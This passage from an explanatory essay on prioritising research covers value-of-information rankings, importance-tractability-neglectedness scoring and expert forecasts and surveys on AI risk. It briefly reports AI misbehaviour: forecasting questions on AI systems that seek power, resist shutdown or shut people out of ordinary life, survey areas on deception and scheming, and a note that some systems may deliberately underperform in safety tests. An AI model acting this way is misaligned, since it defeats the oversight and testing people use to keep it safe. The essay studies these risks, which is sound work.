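| Minimax regret | Medium | High | Medium | $78m | 21.5 | 24.2 | 16.2 |
| Harvard and FEEM estimates, worst-case rule | High | Low | High | $239m | 21.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |

Solar power and biofuels were the most disputed technologies, and Baker and colleagues suggest further studies of both. The published costs allow a rough estimate of the potential value of settling the dispute. If each team is equally likely to be right, the equal-weights portfolio costs about $20.5 trillion on average. Knowing in advance which team is right would lower the average to $19.7 trillion. Harvard's and FEEM's estimates favour the same portfolio, so a study would only need to show whether UMass's estimates are right.

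There is some reason to doubt these trillion-dollar estimates, though. Two of the 13 portfolios differ only in whether biofuels get low or medium funding. Medium funding lowers costs by $4.7 trillion under UMass's estimates, but raises them by $0.5 trillion under Harvard's and $0.2 trillion under FEEM's. The additional research costs $2.3 million a year, far too little to explain those increases, and it is hard to see why studying biofuels would make the climate target more expensive to meet. Harvard's distributions did not separate biofuels from biomass electricity, so the analysts assumed that funding was split evenly between them. Either that assumption or sampling error may explain the increases.

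By the paper's own figures, three of the 13 portfolios also should not be on the list. One matches the UMass favourite except that it has high nuclear funding, and it costs more under all three teams' estimates. The other two are dominated in the same way. Removing all three would not change the status of electricity from biomass and nuclear power, so the main finding holds. It still depends on GCAM and the 2°C target, and Baker and colleagues expect that other models would rank the portfolios differently.

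They also varied the weights on the three teams and counted how often each funding level appeared in the best portfolios. High biofuels funding was in the best portfolio for only 16% of the weightings, but in at least one of the top three portfolios for 79%. These counts can help negotiators find an acceptable compromise, although they treat all weightings as equally likely.

The study counts research spending as a cost but sets no limit on it. If a government could spend no more than $100 million a year, it could afford five of the 13 portfolios. Other affordable portfolios may have dropped out only because a more expensive one dominated them, so the analysts would have to repeat the comparison among all the portfolios within the budget.

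### Scoring by importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders have no model like GCAM and need to compare problems as different as malaria and climate change. A common shortcut is to score each problem on three factors. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines the factors as how much good it would do to solve the problem, what fraction of it doubling the resources would solve, and how many resources it already receives.

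MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, show how the factors fit together. Let $V$ be the expected value of the world, $X$ the progress on a problem and $W$ the work already devoted to it. The value of a little more work is

$$\frac{dV}{dW} = \underbrace{\frac{dV}{dX}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{dX}{dW/W}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{W}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

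The $W$ in the second factor cancels the $W$ in the third, so the formula is exact if the funder estimates each factor correctly at the current level of work. 80,000 Hours uses logarithmic scores, in which two points represent a factor of ten, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors.

The split is most useful when returns are logarithmic, $X = a\log W$. Every doubling of work then achieves the same progress, and tractability is the constant $a$. A funder can estimate $a$ once and use neglectedness to account for diminishing returns. If returns are linear, $X = W$, the formula makes tractability equal to $W$, so the problem seems to become more tractable as more people work on it, which exactly offsets the fall in neglectedness. MacAskill and colleagues therefore suggest a different measure, *leverage*, which is the progress per unit of additional work divided by the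 average progress per unit of work needed to solve the whole problem. Leverage is always 1 when returns are linear.

With logarithmic returns, the shortcut also gives a rule for dividing a budget. Suppose importance times tractability is 60 for problem A and 40 for problem B, and A now receives 90 units of money while B receives 10. Another unit is worth about $60/90 = 0.67$ in A and $40/10 = 4$ in B, so a small donor should give to B. Someone who controlled all 100 units would split them 60 to 40, because an extra unit would then be worth 1 in either problem. This is one reason a large group should usually spread its efforts over several problems, as 80,000 Hours recommends.

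If other funders had already made that split, B would still receive less money than A, but it would no longer be a better choice. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* similarly argues that neglectedness is a weak guide when other funders are well informed and share the donor's values, even if returns diminish.

The shortcut also fails when progress is worth nothing until it reaches a threshold. *Against neglectedness* raises this problem for projects that do little good until all their parts come together. With the safeguard, for example, the first 5 units of cost reduction are worth nothing, and each of the next 18 is worth 1. Nobody has yet worked on its cost, so it scores well on neglectedness even though a little work would be useless.

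80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction in it. For the safeguard, a 20% chance of the full cost reduction is worth 3.6, while a guaranteed reduction one-fifth as large is worth nothing. Treating the two as equal is reasonable only if each bit of progress is about equally valuable. Even then, a funder who cares especially about avoiding the worst outcomes may reject it.

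The way a funder defines a problem can also distort its scores. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on such rough estimates, gives an example. A campaigner makes a cause 1,000 times as important by adding a group of neglected and almost unsolvable problems to it. People who use the framework sometimes assume that tractability varies by no more than a factor of 100, so they lower the tractability score by at most that much. The cause now looks ten times better, although any donation would pay for the same work as before. A similar error arises when someone measures the importance of a broad problem but counts only the spending on a narrow part of it.

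According to the essay, the method is safest for narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. If returns are also roughly logarithmic and the problems don't interact, the scores should usually rank problems in the same order as a full calculation, but they are much less precise. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points, which corresponds to a hundredfold difference in value. A funder can use the scores to help decide which broad problems to look at, but can't use them to distinguish a hazard study worth 20 from a cheaper safeguard worth 18, or to see that the two together are worth no more than the hazard study alone.

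## Ranking questions about AI risk

Research funders who want to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence have less information than a government planning an energy budget. They have no accepted model of how AI could cause a catastrophe and no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate probabilities. Most attempts to rank open questions about AI therefore rely on asking people what they believe.

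### Questions that would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute applied the value of information to AI risk in a project from May 2022 to October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the project's interviews with 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. A conditional tree arranges such events by date and shows the probability of extinction at the end of each branch. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions with precise criteria.

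Eight skilled forecasters, who on average put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, then rated a shorter list. For each question, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of extinction if the answer was "yes". The researchers scored the question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{H(u) - c\,H(u_1) - (1-c)\,H(u_0)}{H(u)}$$

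Here $u$ is the forecaster's current probability of extinction, $c$ is the probability of a "yes", $u_1$ and $u_0$ are the probabilities of extinction after a "yes" and a "no", and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The top line is the expected information gain. A score of 100% would mean the answer settles whether extinction will happen.

For example, one question asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life by 2030. One forecaster gave this a probability of 0.5% and said a "yes" would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. A "no" would lower it to about 0.05%, so the score is 25%.

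The table shows average scores for some of the questions. The last column comes from a separate group of 11 experts, who on average put the probability of extinction at 17%.

| Question | Year | Forecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
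| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High spending on AI, with few signs of safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No capable and aligned general AI system exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
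| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |

The last question was the best of ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The forecasters rated 13 interview questions, and nine of them scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones (p = .025). For later questions, the difference was elevenfold but not statistically significant.

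The comparison is somewhat biased towards the interview questions. People on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, which may not be the most informative about extinction. The eight forecasters had also helped to screen the 75 questions, and most of the questions on the shorter list had done well in that screening. But even without the top 2030 question, the average for the other interview questions is about seven times that for the platform questions.

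The order within the list is much less certain. The 25% score accounts for most of the 3.55% average for that question, and the other seven forecasters' scores average about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because one unusual opinion in a small group may represent many people in a larger one. They also found no statistically significant difference between any two questions on the shorter list.

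Another difficulty is that the most informative answers may arrive too late to use. The experts' scores averaged 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for those resolving between 2040 and 2070.

### When a forecast changes but the action does not

The score measures how much an answer would change a forecast of extinction, which can differ from how much it would improve a decision. In the hazard example, suppose the forecast is about whether the hazard is real. Under the starting beliefs, an unmistakable warning sign has a 15% chance of appearing and would raise $p$ from 0.5 to 1. If no sign appears, $p$ falls to 0.41. The warning sign question scores 17%, but answering it is worth nothing to the decision maker, because she restricts the activity either way. Answering the safeguard question is worth 9, but the question scores zero because a working safeguard doesn't make the hazard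 any more or less likely to be real.

A forecast of extinction is harder to interpret, because extinction depends on how people respond as well as on how dangerous AI is. The researchers estimate that the experts would think extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life than if this did not happen. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, since such an event might push governments to take the danger seriously. The institute replied that only a few experts had rated the question, and that they may not have expected such an event to prompt a useful response. In another of the institute's projects, a similar group would have become less worried after a series of AI disasters that caused many deaths or great damage, mostly because of the response they expected.

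If an event revealed a greater danger and prompted an equally strong response, the two effects would cancel out and the forecast would stay the same. The question would then score zero even though its answer had changed what governments did.

The study's figures can also show how the value of a question depends on the decision. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1,000, and a policy that halves its probability costs 1. The policy is worthwhile if the probability of extinction is above 0.2%. The forecaster who started at 0.1% would adopt it only after the event with a probability of 0.5%, so knowing the answer in advance is worth about 0.25. On the experts' average figures, even a "no" would leave the probability of extinction at about 8%, so they would adopt the policy either way and the answer is worth nothing to them.

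### What would bring the two sides together

In April and May 2023, the institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions whose answers by 2030 could change their minds. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included a lasting collapse of civilisation, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants gave reasons unrelated to the debate for their changes.

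The institute used a second measure, the *value of discrimination*, to find the questions that would do most to settle the dispute. McCaslin and colleagues explain that this is the present disagreement between two people minus the disagreement they expect once the question is answered. Since the two may disagree about how likely each answer is, the calculation uses a compromise between their probabilities. A question can be informative to both people and still have no value of discrimination, for instance if the answer would make both of them more worried.

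One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators such as ARC Evals (now METR) would find before 2030 that AI systems could act autonomously and resist shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow the gap by an expected 5% or so, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

The sceptics tended to learn more from questions about concrete harm, while the concerned participants learned more from questions about advanced capabilities and whether researchers had aligned AI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that this may reflect different expectations about alignment. Sceptics often see it as an ordinary technical problem that people will probably solve when they need to, so news of a solution would not change their forecasts much.

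Other parts of the dispute are hard to test by 2030. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing every human would be difficult. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The two groups were much closer when the institute asked about severe harm over the next thousand years, including very low well-being and large falls in population. The median forecast was 30% among sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon the harm will come and what form it will take.

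Closing the gap may also matter less than it seems. One sceptical participant thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If the two groups would support the same policy, studying which policy works would be more useful than finding out which group is right.

### Later ratings and questions written by AI

The institute surveyed the forecasters again in early 2024, and seven of the eight took part. Their average probability of extinction was now 0.94%, because two had raised theirs about fourfold. This survey covered combinations of four top questions, so it did not repeat the original ratings. McCaslin and colleagues suggested asking participants for new forecasts as the questions resolve, starting in 2030, to see whether they change their minds as much as they expected.

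A question about an event can resolve early only if the event happens, and the criteria are strict. The power-seeking question, for example, requires developers to try to disable or destroy an AI system after it behaves in one of the listed ways, at a cost of more than $5 million. A report that an AI system had hacked a company would not be enough.

Because the interviews took so much work, McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models might make it easier to generate or filter questions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write informative questions. Three of the six researchers are from the institute. The team gave eight models recent news about 293 events on the prediction market Polymarket and asked for a related question that would resolve within a given 30-day window. They then measured how far the market's forecast moved when the question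 resolved.

The best model averaged 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for a moment chosen at random and 0.129 for the moment with the largest move in hindsight. Only three models did significantly better than random timing. The most capable models generally did best, and newer ones may do better still. Dai and colleagues could not test the latest models, because those might have learned the outcomes in training.

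Small differences in a question's wording had large effects on its score. After jewels were stolen from the Louvre, traders were forecasting whether any would be returned. One model's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the market moved by 0.135 bits when they did. Another model's question was whether the police would arrest and charge a suspect. It scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted. A funder who waits for very strong evidence may likewise learn little new.

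*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model can predict which factual questions its own forecasts will disagree about, using 59 basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus. The models' predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random baseline did. Comparing several independent forecasts worked better, and for the basketball games, five forecasts out of nine were enough to find 61% of the distinct disagreements. Disagreements within a model may not be the ones that divide experts, but the result suggests that anyone using a model to list research questions should have it analyse the decision many times and compare the answers, instead of asking for a list.

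### Surveys of research priorities and risks

A funder can also ask experts which research is most promising. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of harm that kills over 100 people or costs over $10 billion. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" score is the product of its two average ratings.

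| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
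| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The top area's rank depends on very few people. If one of its four tractability raters had rated it one point lower, its score would have been 20 and it would have come third. Experts also chose which areas to rate, so they may have favoured their own. The broader pattern is more convincing, since research on testing and monitoring did well across many areas with different raters, while traditional machine-learning theory mostly ranked near the bottom.

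The scores also measure agreement, and two experts can strongly agree that progress would be "significant" while having very different amounts in mind. Unlike the scores from 80,000 Hours, promise scores don't show how many times better one area is than another.

The ranking also depends on the $10 million figure. Access control, which limits who can use or tamper with a model, is rated among the most important areas but scores low on tractability. As with the expensive safeguard, a small grant may achieve nothing where a large programme would succeed. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list such areas separately for funders with more money and patience.

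Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a much larger panel but asked about risks instead of research. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for the years 2025 to 2030 in a three-round Delphi study, in which people give anonymous ratings, see each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

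The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They rated dangerous capabilities, such as deception and designing weapons, and competition between developers or states as the most severe risks. On average, they put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition.

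The experts also considered a scenario with practical measures against each risk. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Their estimate for competition fell to 10% or less, a drop of at least 6.6 percentage points.

That reduction is useful evidence, but it is the expected effect of a whole set of measures. The experts rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility, and none of these ratings measures how much a particular research project would achieve. If existing measures would reduce a risk, the priority may be to adopt them, and more research could add little. A severe risk that remains may need new solutions, or researchers may be unable to do much about it.

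### Testing an AI policy across many futures

Analysts could also use exploratory models to stress-test AI policies, and the institute's 2024 survey provides some of what they would need. The forecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. Extinction was 10.7 times as likely as in their present average forecast if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. But the survey did not compare policies across these futures, so it cannot show which policy would be most robust.

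A very simple model can show what adding a policy would involve. Suppose a regulator tests every new AI system before release. A share $d$ of the systems is dangerous, the test misses a share $m$ of those, and developers submit $n$ systems. If each result is independent, the probability that the regulator releases at least one dangerous system is

$$1 - (1 - dm)^n$$

If $d$ is 5% and $m$ is 20%, the chance that at least one dangerous system passes the test is about 10% for 10 systems but 63% for 100. To keep it at about 10% for 100 systems, the regulator would need a test that misses only 2% of dangerous systems. If the regulator treats anything much above 10% as a failure, whether the policy fails depends on the product of $d$, $m$ and $n$. A survey that asked about the three numbers separately might not reveal this.

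Engineers could study how to reduce $m$, while policy researchers could study whether limiting releases would be easier. Researchers should also check the model's assumption of independence. If all the dangerous systems share a flaw that the test cannot detect, they could all pass. Some systems may also deliberately perform badly in tests, which O'Brien and colleagues include under hidden capabilities. If so, $m$ could rise as AI becomes more capable, which would make an estimate based on today's systems too low.

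A larger model could include competition between developers, the time governments take to respond and the benefits of AI systems. As in the California water study, it could show which assumptions a policy depends on, but its failure rates would not be forecasts.

### Using the rankings to fund research

The existing rankings are most useful for listing candidates. Expert interviews produced questions that popular platforms had missed, and the priorities survey found several areas that its raters considered important and ready for funding. The evidence is too weak to choose between adjacent items in a ranking. None of the exercises estimates how much an extra grant would reduce expected loss, or how the value of one project changes when someone funds another.

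A funder could get closer to that by asking forecasters for different probabilities. In the original study, forecasters gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of extinction after a "yes". To inform a choice between two policies, she would instead need the probability of a "yes" and four probabilities of catastrophe, one for each combination of policy and answer. She could then combine these probabilities with the losses from the policies and from a catastrophe, calculate each question's EVPPI for each forecaster, and see whether the ranking changed.

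The longer method would take more of the experts' time, and McCaslin and colleagues already found it hard to keep experts involved in the rating stage. Their forecasters also struggled at first to give conditional probabilities that were consistent with each other. A funder should therefore reserve the method for perhaps five or ten questions that have passed a quick screening. The screening should keep questions about whether a policy works, even if they hardly change anyone's forecast of extinction.
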